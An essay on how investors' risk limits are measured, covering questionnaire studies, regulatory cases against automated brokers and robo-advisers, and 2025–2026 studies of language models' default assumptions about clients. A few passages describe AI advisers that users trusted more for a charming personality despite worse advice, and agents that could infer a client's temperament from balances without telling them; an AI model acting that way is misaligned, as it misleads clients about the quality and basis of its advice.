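Scores on risk questionnaires are fairly stable over time. *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested 1,507 people on 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some six months later. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking were much more consistent than their choices in gambling tasks. This favours the plain questions in most questionnaires over games with imaginary lotteries.

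Researchers disagree about whether a crash makes investors more averse to risk. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018) surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 crisis and found that their risk aversion had risen substantially. Standard explanations such as lost wealth did not account for the rise, and the three economists suspected fear. In a laboratory test, students who had just watched a scene from a horror film valued a gamble 27% lower than students who had not. But in *Who Takes Risks When and Why*, Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013) questioned customers of a British online broker every three months from September 2008 and found that their attitudes to risk hardly changed. The customers did change how much risk and return they expected from the market, and their willingness to invest changed with those expectations.

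For a robo-adviser the practical result may be the same, because the answer to a question like "What would you do if your portfolio fell 20%?" reflects both fear and forecasts. Suppose the house buyer retakes the questionnaire after the 34% fall and now answers "sell some", which scores one point instead of three. The total drops from 14 to 12, and the target from 80% in equities to 60%. The software would have bought $3,264 of equities to restore the old mix, but now it sells $5,472. Ignoring the new answer would also be wrong, since the client may have learned something true about how they handle losses. Before selling, a firm could reasonably ask whether anything in the client's life has changed.

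Questionnaire scores only weakly predict what people own. Joachim Klement's *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), a review for the CFA Institute's research foundation, concluded that standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the differences between investors' holdings of risky assets. This could mean that the questionnaires are poor or that advisers and clients ignore good ones.

### Human advisers and their clients' portfolios

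There is good evidence that human advisers largely ignore what they know about a client. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined records from four Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The records included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge. All the recorded traits together explained only 12% of the variation in how much of their portfolios clients held in equities. The identity of a client's adviser alone explained 22%, and the adviser and traits together explained 30%.

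Advisers did pay some attention to their clients. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. The share in risky assets peaked at 75% before age 40 and fell by 5 to 10 percentage points as retirement approached. But similar clients of different advisers often had very different portfolios. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th raised the equity share by 20 percentage points. The house buyer with $60,000 would then have another $12,000 in equities and lose another $4,080 in a 34% fall.

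One innocent explanation is that cautious people choose cautious advisers. Another is that advisers know things the records leave out, such as a planned house purchase. Foerster and colleagues tested these explanations by following clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual mix and towards the new one's. Since these clients had not chosen to switch, a change in their plans probably doesn't explain the shift.

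Advisers seem to have given clients the portfolios they liked themselves. Over half of the advisers kept their own investments at their firm, and in an earlier version of the paper, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) reported that an adviser's own risk-taking was by far the strongest predictor of how much risk the clients took. Clients paid 2.5% of their assets a year for this advice, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of investments by age alone.

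A robo-adviser therefore does not have to be very good to fit portfolios to clients better than this. But its record depends on more than how it scores the questionnaire. Firms have failed to ask about a limit, checked the answer badly, and acted in their own interest despite what they knew.

### Answers that nobody checked

The clearest examples of bad checking come from options trading. Some options strategies can lose more than the customer put in, so American brokers must approve each customer before letting them trade options. Several brokers automated these approvals with a questionnaire much like a robo-adviser's, except that the result was a yes or no instead of a portfolio.

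In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Much of the case concerned misleading information and system outages, but it also covered how Robinhood approved customers for options trading. FINRA found that since December 2017 the company had relied on what it called "option account approval bots", with limited supervision by staff. The bots often approved people whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of the customers they approved either failed Robinhood's own criteria or had accounts with warning signs. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

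The South Carolina Attorney General's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), a state order issued two years later, describes the process in more detail. The algorithm reviewed information such as income, liquid net worth, employment, experience, objective and risk tolerance, and gave a decision almost instantly. Staff did not verify what applicants reported about themselves, and rejected applicants could submit again. The order's examples of what the algorithm reviewed do not include when a customer would need the money. Robinhood (2021) wrote that it had reviewed accounts monthly since April 2020, downgrading those that no longer qualified, and had tightened its criteria that September.

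Other brokers made similar mistakes. Webull required three years of options experience for trading spreads, which are combinations of options, but FINRA found that it had approved more than 2,500 customers under 21. People generally cannot open their own brokerage account before 18, so software could have caught these approvals by checking the customers' ages. Because of programming errors, Webull also approved 9,000 accounts for customers who had said they had no investment experience, which should have disqualified them. Webull paid $3 million in 2023 without admitting or denying the charges.

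Massachusetts regulators alleged that Fidelity customers could keep reapplying with different answers until the system accepted them, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fidelity Fined $1.7M for Lax Approval of Options Traders* (2023). The state fined the firm $750,000, and FINRA fined it $900,000. TD Ameritrade agreed to pay $600,000 in April 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It had approved more than 1,200 customers for the highest levels of options trading although they had earlier reported too little experience, according to GRC Report's *TD Ameritrade Fined $600,000 by FINRA Over Flawed Options Trading Approval System*. The system rejected one man's first five applications, in which he reported less than a year of experience, then approved his sixth, in which he claimed six to nine years.

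An age check would not have stopped him, because he was old enough for the claim to be possible, but comparing his new application with the old ones would have. People who can reapply immediately also learn which answers get approved, and after a few attempts their answers reflect the approval criteria more than their own circumstances. Fidelity's remedies dealt with both problems. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* reports that the firm added an automated age check, limited how often customers could apply, and verified large changes in their reported finances or experience.

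These failures occurred across the industry. In August 2021, FINRA opened a review of options approvals at a range of brokers, which led to four formal enforcement actions (FINRA, 2022). However, none of the remedies would reveal the house deposit, because they catch answers that contradict each other or the facts on file, and a client can leave out a planned purchase without contradicting either.

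### Portfolios that suited the firm

Schwab's robo-adviser failed at a later step, the choice of how much cash each portfolio would hold. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures said the cash levels came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab had actually set them in advance with its own revenue in mind, at between about 6% and 29% depending on the portfolio. Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the same amount of risk. The cash went to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

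Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees, but the cash held in client accounts had the same effect as a fee. If a $60,000 account is 10% cash and the bank lends that cash at 2 percentage points more than it pays the client, the bank makes $120 a year. That is 0.2% of the account, close to the 0.25% that some competitors charged openly.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, $187 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* reported that a federal judge had dismissed a class action by clients the week before. The clients had alleged that the cash cost investors as much as $500 million in missed gains.

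No improvement to the questionnaire would have prevented this, because the conflict was built into the model portfolios. Holding more cash made the portfolios safer, so it didn't expose clients to losses they couldn't bear, and the house buyer might even have benefited. But it limited growth, and the other half of the instruction was "grow this". An agent that watched only for breaches of a loss limit would not notice this harm.

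Wealthfront put clients' money into a fund in which the firm had its own interest, without asking them first. Early in 2018 it launched a risk parity fund, which tries to balance the risk from different kinds of asset and not just the amounts invested in them. Such funds generally hold a lot of bonds and use borrowing or derivatives to raise the return. Wealthfront added the fund automatically to taxable accounts of more than $100,000 unless the client opted out, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Wealthfront Wants to Make Investing Complicated Again*. For many clients it moved as much as 20% of their assets, and the fund lost 9% in its first four months, according to Zweig's *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own*.

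The house buyer's account would have been too small to qualify. A client with $120,000 could have had $24,000 in the fund and lost $2,160, or 1.8% of the account, which would rarely ruin anyone's plans. The stronger objection is about consent. In the small print of its launch announcement, Wealthfront (2018) warned that the fund was only for investors who understood derivatives, were "willing to assume a high degree of risk" and intended to monitor it actively. Yet it treated clients who said nothing as meeting these conditions, even though most people use a robo-adviser so that they don't have to monitor anything.

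The fund also brought in money by charging 0.5% a year, compared with an average of 0.15% for the other funds in Wealthfront's portfolios. The original fee would have come to roughly $4.5 million a year on the about $900 million committed to the fund. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy* (2018) pointed out that the company had previously criticised competitors for selling their own products. Micah Hauptman of the Consumer Federation of America told the publication that derivatives could push the true cost as high as 1.25%. In Wealthfront's defence, it announced the fund publicly, allowed clients to leave, and halved the fee within a few months. Its spokeswoman said most clients shared the company's excitement about the launch.

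When the fund closed in January 2025, defaults again decided what happened to clients' money. If clients with customised portfolios had not removed the fund themselves, Wealthfront replaced it with three others, putting 60% in American shares and the rest in bonds, according to its *Important Updates Regarding the Risk Parity Fund*. A client who never responded to any messages could have had their investments changed twice.

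### The morning Betterment stopped trading

On Friday 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment suspended trading from the market's opening at 9:30 until noon. Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval* reported that the company, which then managed $4.8 billion, wanted to spare clients the higher cost of trading in a volatile market. InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) reported that Betterment told the financial advisers who used its platform about the halt, but not its retail clients.

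Betterment's client agreement allowed it to suspend access without notice when markets were volatile. Its spokesman argued that people were mistaking a discretionary adviser for a day-trading platform, and that human advisers delay trades all the time. Competitors including SigFig and Wealthfront operated as normal. SigFig's chief executive said a halt made sense only when trades were not executing properly, which was not the case that morning. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports that investment professionals disagreed over whether the decision was prudent or paternalistic.

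The halt probably did little damage. Share sales in the United States then took three business days to settle, so a client who sold at noon would have received the cash on the same day as one who sold at 9:30. The delay could have affected the sale price, but most long-term savers may well have benefited from being unable to sell in a panic for two and a half hours.

But Betterment had not asked its clients which they would prefer, and a clause in an agreement is a poor substitute for asking. Matthew Fronczke, a consultant, told InvestmentNews that a traditional adviser would have discussed the request with the client, and that withdrawing money could have been in a client's interest. A client with a payment due might have had good reason to sell before prices fell further. Betterment's mistake was smaller than Schwab's or Wealthfront's, and the company had no obvious profit to gain from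 it. Messaging clients at 9:30 and giving them a way to override the pause would have answered most of the criticism.

### Consistency and its limits

Defenders of robo-advisers argue that, whatever its faults, the software applies a client's profile more consistently than human advisers do. Within one firm this is true almost by definition, because two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. The differences that Foerster and colleagues found between advisers in Canada cannot arise there.

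Software can also make investors more consistent. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied customers of an Indian broker who began using an automated portfolio tool. Those who had owned only a few shares became better diversified, and users in general became less prone to habits such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers. The study measured how well people invested, but not whether their portfolios fitted needs they had never mentioned.

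Recommendations vary much more between firms. FINRA's 2016 report included a comparison by the research company Cerulli of what seven digital advisers recommended to the same imaginary client, a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in equities ranged from 51% to 90%. How much risk a client takes can therefore depend on which app they choose, as it can with human advisers.

A firm's employees can also bypass its software. In September 2026 the SEC fined Zoe Financial, a service that matches investors with human advisers, $450,000 over an undisclosed referral conflict. *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict* (Almazora, 2026) reports that its salespeople often went beyond the matching algorithm when they recommended advisers. That case was about choosing an adviser, not a portfolio, but a robo-adviser's staff could bypass its questionnaire in the same way.

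Consistency also spreads mistakes. If a scoring rule costs one client a house deposit, it will do the same to every client who gives the same five answers, while some human advisers would have remembered to ask what the money was for. But a firm that discovers the error can correct it for everyone at once. Fidelity only had to write its age check once, whereas changing how 10,000 Canadian advisers choose portfolios would mean persuading each of them that their clients are different from them.

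## What language models assume about a client's risk tolerance

A language model given $60,000 and the instruction "grow this" can choose a portfolio without asking the client anything, whereas a robo-adviser at least uses a questionnaire, even if it asks the wrong questions. Any portfolio suits a particular time horizon, tolerance for loss and level of other savings, so when the client hasn't stated these, the model in effect assumes them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these default assumptions and what changes them, though nearly all test models that give advice rather than trade.

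### The default investor

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) tested three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The prompt told each model only to suppose that it was an individual investor. Each model then answered a seven-question Schwab risk questionnaire 100 times. GPT-4o came out as a moderately aggressive investor and gave the most varied answers. Gemini and Llama came out as moderate, with Llama slightly more cautious.

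For the house buyer, whose horizon is 14 months, the default horizon is a bigger problem than the default risk tolerance. Only one of the 300 completed questionnaires had a horizon of less than three years, and six had a horizon of three to five years.

Small details in the prompt changed the risk scores considerably. Gemini's average score was 20 by default, 9.7 when the prompt described a risk-averse individual, and 8.1 when it described someone of below-average wealth. GPT-4o's score fell from 24.7 to 9.6 for a person with no investing experience, below its 11.4 for a risk-averse one. Poorer people can usually afford only smaller losses, but several of the questions were about willingness to take risks rather than capacity. An agent that can see a client's balances might similarly infer the client's temperament from them without telling the client.

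Answering a form as an imaginary investor is different from advising a real one. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied advice, mainly from GPT-5.2, by simulating people who followed it from age 22 until death. On average, the advice put about 65% of their savings in equities, and the share declined after about age 45. If the house buyer held 65% in equities, a 34% fall in stock prices would leave $46,740, just enough for the deposit. A 50% fall would leave $40,500, which is too little.

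Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that this default advice would suit someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 5.2, which is moderately cautious. A textbook formula from the economist Robert Merton gives the best share in equities as the expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by the product of the coefficient and the variance of returns. With the study's assumptions of a 6.4% excess return and a 20% standard deviation, the best share is 0.064 ÷ (5.2 × 0.04), or 31%.

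The formula ignores wages, however. Someone with decades of pay ahead can hold more of their savings in shares, because that future pay is safer than shares are. So 65% in shares is reasonable for a moderately cautious person who will keep earning and does not need the money for years, but much too high for an equally cautious person who is about to spend three-quarters of it.

### What people leave out of their prompts

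Most studies of AI advice use client descriptions that researchers wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues instead asked 1,000 American adults to write their own, and kept 952 of the responses. Each person described their finances and asked for advice, first on spending and then on how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

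Choukhmane and colleagues found that only 40% of investing prompts mentioned risk preference, even when the survey asked about stocks and safer options. Across all three prompts, 43% of people mentioned it. Only 6% of people's prompts mentioned liquidity, but 84% of GPT-5.2's answers did, mostly because the model tends to recommend an emergency fund.

These figures are approximate because they come from matching keywords. The list for liquidity includes "emergency fund" and "withdraw", but a client who wrote "I'm buying a house next year" would count under housing, so more than 6% of people probably revealed some need for cash. The gap is still large, and it is encouraging that the model raised the subject when clients had not.

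One exchange in the study shows that this is much harder for an agent that trades. A simulated 26-year-old with $24,380 in savings complained that safe accounts no longer paid much, but did not say when they would need the money. GPT-5.2 recommended index funds for money they could leave for at least five years, and savings accounts or Treasury securities for goals one to five years away. This was good advice, and someone planning to buy a house might have realised from it that their deposit belonged in the second group.

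But the simulation needed amounts to continue, so the researchers had a second model, GPT-5 Mini, convert the text into numbers. It put $12,445 of that year's $17,845 in savings, about 70%, into diversified share funds, although it was still unknown when the client would need the money. An adviser can write "it depends on when you need it" and leave the decision to the client, but a trading agent has to choose a number or ask, so the same model may be safer as an adviser than as a trader.

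The advice also depended on who had written the prompt. Choukhmane and colleagues ran separate simulations with prompts from different groups and kept everything else the same. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to portfolios with 2.35 percentage points less in risky assets than prompts from people with high literacy. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about 4% less saving than prompts from those who had, with no clear difference in investment risk. By age 60, each of these groups had accumulated roughly 4% to 6% less wealth than its counterpart, although the model had no information that they needed different portfolios.

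### Job loss and portfolio drift

A client's risk capacity changes when they lose their job, and GPT-5.2 advised clients poorly in this situation. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, income fell by about half on job loss, and people who followed the model's advice cut their spending by about half too, even when they had plenty of savings. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly advised clients to build an emergency fund, but it did not advise them to draw on it enough after they lost their jobs. A structured prompt that gave the client's full financial position and asked for professional life-cycle planning made the spending cut smaller and the recovery faster.

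The advice also failed to rebalance portfolios, and the structured prompt did not fix this. The researchers compared the actual change in each portfolio's equity share with the change that would have occurred without any trading. A slope of 0 between the two means the investor fully restores the old mix, and a slope of 1 means they let it drift. For GPT-5.2's advice, the slope was 1.01 with ordinary prompts and 1.00 with the structured one. An earlier study of real investors had found a slope of about 0.5.

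Drift doesn't always harm the client. If the house buyer held 60% in equities and these rose by half, the account would be worth $78,000 with 69% in equities, and the gains would make the deposit safer than before. But a 34% fall in equities would now cause a drawdown of 23.5% instead of 20.4%. If the client's limit was a percentage drawdown, the agent could breach it without making any trades.

The study's design may explain part of this. Each simulated year began with a new query, and the model had no memory of its earlier recommendations, so it had no target to return to. The advice also tended to cover where to put new savings but not what to do with existing ones. An agent that stores its target allocation and checks it every month might do better. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar main results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so the weaknesses are probably not unique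 to GPT-5.2.

### Same client, different portfolio

Models also disagree about clients whose circumstances they know. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Agliata and Hasso (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented clients. Each profile listed nine attributes, including risk tolerance, horizon, goal, income and age. Each model had to choose one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in equities and the rest in bonds, and could not decline or refer the client elsewhere. Agliata and Hasso repeated every query five times.

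Each model recommended the same portfolio all five times for between 83% and 92% of clients, but all three models agreed on only 72.9% of clients. GPT and Gemini usually recommended the same portfolio, while Claude often recommended the middle portfolio when the other two recommended the safest.

| | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended 30% equities | 48.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |
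| Recommended 60% equities | 31.9% | 30.8% | 49.8% |
| Recommended 90% equities | 19.4% | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| Odds ratio, house deposit | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Odds ratio, education | 0.31 | 0.18 | 2.95 |
| Odds ratio, age 62 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The odds ratios compare clients who are otherwise identical. The age row compares a client of 62 with one of 28. Changing the goal from retirement to a house deposit cut GPT's odds of making a riskier recommendation to 7% of their previous level, but Claude's only to 63%. Compared with saving for retirement, saving for education made riskier recommendations less likely from GPT and Gemini but more likely from Claude.

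Risk tolerance and horizon mattered most in all three models, which is consistent with a suitability rule. Saving for a house deposit had an additional effect, even with the horizon held constant. That is defensible, since a person can retire a year late more easily than complete a house purchase with too little money.

The choice between the first two portfolios could determine whether the house buyer can buy the house. The prompt gave the three portfolios' worst historical losses as 16%, 34% and 50%. A 16% loss would leave $50,400 of the $60,000, while a 34% loss would leave too little for the deposit. But the experiment didn't test a client like this. The shortest horizon was five years, and there was no option to hold cash.

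### How much of the profile affects the advice

A language model can mention every fact about a client in its explanation and still base the portfolio on one of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested for this with 1,000 artificial client profiles and a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. They fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommended amounts from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

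For GPT-4o, stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight for equities. Ross and Lo also calculated a concentration score by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding the results. A score of 1 means a single detail carries all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, since 0.88 squared is 0.77. An earlier version of *One Size Fits None*, for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference, tested only GPT-4o and compared its advice to a decision tree, a short series of if-then rules.

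That result comes from a model released in 2024, and newer models spread the weight more widely. In GPT-5.4, risk tolerance carried 55% of the weight for equities, and the client's liquid assets became the most important detail for cash and savings. Ross and Lo still conclude that the models give most weight to a client's willingness to take risk and too little to their capacity to take it.

The weights alone can't prove that the advice was unsuitable. Suppose an excellent adviser followed clients' stated risk tolerance but recommended cash to anyone who needed the money within two years. If few clients had such a short horizon, the horizon would carry little weight in a statistical model of that adviser's decisions. Ross and Lo's shortest horizon was a band of one to five years, which would put the house buyer in the same group as someone with five years to recover from a crash. Finding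 out whether a model respects a hard limit requires testing it on clients for whom the limit matters.

Other evidence suggests that models neglect risk capacity. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in its own language. The models' explanations referred to local conditions, but their advice was nearly uniform and did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

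Giving a model tools helped only partly. When web search was optional, the models in Ross and Lo's study used it for less than 1% of clients. When the researchers required it, portfolios became better diversified, but those from the three GPT-5.4 models also became more alike across clients. This is unsurprising, because a search for current interest rates returns much the same information for every client. A trading agent would learn more about the house buyer from their bank records than from the web.

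### How one answer changes the portfolio

If stated risk tolerance has so much influence, it matters how well clients can state it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. The question offered four answers, from taking substantial risks to taking none, and 41% of people chose a different one the second time.

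The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households and changed only the risk answer. Where the answer differed between the two years, the recommended share in equities moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating a request with the same risk answer moved it by about 4 points at most. On the house buyer's $60,000, a 30-point difference is $18,000 in equities, which would lose $6,120 in a 34% fall. Younger clients got the least stable advice. Across all households, including those whose answers stayed the same, the average change was 20 points for people under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 or over.

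Some of the clients had really changed their minds, particularly as the financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the advice changed by a similar amount in a test on people in Basel and Berlin, who answered a similar question six months apart with no crisis in between.

Statistics offers a way to discount an unreliable answer. An adviser can estimate a client's true attitude as m + λ(x − m), where x is the client's answer, m is the answer that their other details would predict, and λ is the weight that the answer deserves. The weight depends on the answer's reliability, ρ, and on the share of the variation in answers that the other details explain, R²:

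λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ was about 0.33. If people like the client usually choose level 2 and the client chooses level 4, the estimate is about 2.7. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on several assumptions, including how far the models already discounted the answers. Under a higher assumed reliability of 0.8, one of the seven models was about right, and the others' advice moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should have.

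Simply warning the models that the answer about risk was unreliable raised the average equity allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who said they would take no financial risk. The models had moved these clients towards a generic middle portfolio. For a client who meant what they said, this overrode one of the few limits they had stated.

Researchers disagree about whether following the client's answer closely is a fault. Ross and Lo cite a study in which Fieberg and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Human advisers are a weak benchmark. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) found that professional and lay advisers considered an investor's characteristics, but that their own characteristics and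 portfolios also influenced their recommendations. Later work by Rumpf and colleagues, which Bakshi and colleagues summarise, found that a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice.

For clients who know how much risk they want to take, that sensitivity is an improvement on the Canadian advisers who gave everyone the portfolio they preferred themselves. It doesn't help the house buyer, whose limit depends on the purchase date rather than on their risk tolerance.

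### Gender, ethnicity and country

When a client leaves facts out, a model may rely on cues about who the client is. Choukhmane and colleagues tested this by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. Women's prompts led to a risky share 0.92 percentage points lower than men's prompts with the same label. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of the writer's actual gender. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from the model's response to the label. They also found that labels for race made practically no difference.

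The gender label has a small effect. For a woman investing $60,000, it lowers the amount in equities by $324, far less than the difference between models. But the effect would apply to every woman who used the model and would compound over a lifetime of saving.

Other models showed different biases. In the study by Agliata and Hasso, Claude recommended riskier portfolios to women than to identical men, while GPT and Gemini showed no clear gender effect. Gemini was slightly more cautious with clients whose names suggested they were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers calculated the size of this effect for a client chosen to make small differences as visible as possible, a 45-year-old with an income of $300,000 and a 30-year horizon. Gemini had a 37% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio if the client's name suggested a white man, and a 27% to 29% chance if it suggested a Black,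 Hispanic or Asian man. The difference between Gemini and the other two models was not statistically significant.

*Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla et al., 2025) asked models to score clients' risk tolerance from profiles that covered ten countries and 16 relevant features. GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles, and the Llama and DeepSeek models differed on which gender they scored higher. No model performed consistently across regions and demographic groups.

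Because the biases have no common direction, a firm can't fix them with one standard correction and would have to test the model it uses. It would also have to test incomplete profiles. Agliata and Hasso acknowledge that their detailed descriptions may have left little room for demographic cues to influence the results. Those cues could matter more when a client says less, such as when an agent has only a customer's name and the instruction "grow this."

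### Alignment training and caution

Some of a model's default attitude to risk comes from its training text. Tim de Silva suggested to Stanford Graduate School of Business that GPT's bias toward saving is unsurprising, because personal finance writers often complain that people save too little.

Alignment, the further training that developers use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, also influences its risk tolerance. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, first posted in 2024, Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng measured the risk preferences of 30 models, which ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking. They found that aligning a model made it more averse to risk. When they had models forecast companies' investment, some alignment improved the forecasts, but too much made them overly cautious. A later version of the paper covers 50 models and reports that the caution persists under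 prompts meant to counteract it.

A developer who trains a model to be less willing to help with dangerous requests could also change how much it puts in equities when a customer says nothing about risk, even though the training had nothing to do with any client's finances. A new version of a model could therefore change the default for every client whose instruction was vague. However, alignment doesn't push all models to the same level of caution. GPT, Gemini and Claude have all had extensive alignment training, and they still disagreed about more than a quarter of Agliata and Hasso's clients.

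A cautious default can lower returns for a client who hasn't stated a limit. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy that compared human and AI advice for hypothetical clients, most of them wealthy. It warns against assuming that cautious advice suits the client, and recommends testing each model on individual clients instead of judging its average advice. The two researchers favour having a model write the first draft and a qualified professional challenge or override it. A professional who knew about the deposit would probably catch the house buyer's problem, but few people investing $60,000 through an app have one to check the advice.

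### Finding out through conversation

Language models have a clear advantage over questionnaires because they can ask follow-up questions about anything. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. In a laboratory, 64 participants discussed investments with AI advisers, which had to find out what each investor wanted and then give guidance on particular assets.

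The AI advisers often did as well as human ones at finding out what investors wanted, but they struggled when an investor's wishes conflicted. The house buyer, for example, wants growth but also needs a fixed sum on a fixed date. An adviser has to notice the conflict and ask which matters more, or suggest splitting the account. When an AI adviser misunderstood an investor, its guidance either made little difference or steered the investor towards unsuitable assets.

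Users trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice. Lo and Ross had worried in 2024 that models would deliver good and bad advice in the same convincing tone, and this finding is some evidence that clients can't tell the two apart. A company that tuned its agent to customers' ratings might make it more charming but its advice less suitable for them.

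Asking the client one question can help a model tell a mistaken answer about risk from a real change. Bakshi and colleagues ran a scripted test on 200 households in which the client's latest answer about risk differed by one level from their previous one. When models gave advice without asking about the change, they moved the recommended share in equities by 33.5 percentage points on average. In another version, the adviser asked about the change first. If the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the recommended share moved by only 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, it moved at least as far as it had without the question. The warning about unreliable answers, by contrast, had weakened the response to both mistakes and real changes.

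These conditions were ideal because the researchers wrote both the question and a clear reply. The models did not have to notice that something was wrong or decide whether asking was worth the interruption, as a trading agent would. There was also an earlier answer to compare with the new one. The house buyer has never given an answer about the deposit, so an agent would have to raise the subject unprompted.

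### From advice to trades

Most of these studies gave the model a client profile, usually a complete one. PortBench, a benchmark for portfolio management, also supplies investor profiles. Such tests can show whether a model uses a fact it is given, but not whether it would notice that the fact was missing. As a next step, Agliata and Hasso propose withholding one financial attribute at a time.

The survey by Choukhmane and colleagues comes closest to real use, because respondents chose what to leave out. But the researchers did not know which commitments respondents had left out, so they could not check whether the advice would have broken any limits. The survey also collected single messages, whereas a real client might mention the deposit in reply to a question.

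A client can ignore poor advice, but an agent's order may go through before the client has read anything. A study that forces a choice among three portfolios also rules out what a careful agent might do first, such as leaving the money in cash and asking the client. A model's default assumption about risk tolerance could be more dangerous in an agent than in an adviser, or less dangerous if the agent investigates before it buys, and advice studies alone can't show which.

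A direct test would give an agent $60,000 and the instruction "grow this" from a simulated client who needs $45,000 for a house deposit in 14 months but mentions it only if asked. In some runs, the account records could include a clue, such as a payment to a mortgage broker. Researchers would record what the agent asked, what it bought and whether the client still had enough for the deposit after a simulated market crash. They would also need to include clients with no such commitment, because an agent that kept everyone's money in cash would protect every deposit but fail most of the clients who wanted growth.

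## Inferring limits from a client's past choices

An agent that can see a client's records could try to learn their limits without asking. What people hold, buy and sell is evidence of how much risk they accept, and they have more reason to take care over these choices than over a questionnaire, because mistakes directly lose them money. This method works best for risk tolerance, because every choice of portfolio depends on it. It works much less well for a limit like the house buyer's, which the client may never have had a reason to act on.

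### Working backwards from a portfolio

For a client choosing between cash and one risky asset, the mean-variance rule is the same as Merton's formula:

w = m ÷ (g × s²)

Here w is the share in the risky asset, m the excess return the client expects, s the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) and g the client's risk aversion. An agent that can see w can turn the rule around:

g = m ÷ (w × s²)

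Suppose a client holds 65% in a share index fund, with an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 16%. Then g is 0.05 ÷ (0.65 × 0.0256), or about 3.0. The agent could reuse that value of g when conditions change. If volatility rose to 20%, for example, the agent would cut the holding to 42%.

But the 5% is the agent's assumption. If the client expected only 3%, the same holding would imply a risk aversion of 1.8. The agent can't tell from the records whether the client expected higher returns or was less averse to risk, because it can infer only the ratio of m to g from the holdings. A wrong assumption matters if the agent combines a risk aversion based on one forecast with a different forecast. For example, an agent that used 1.8 with its own 5% forecast would aim to hold 108% of the account in shares.

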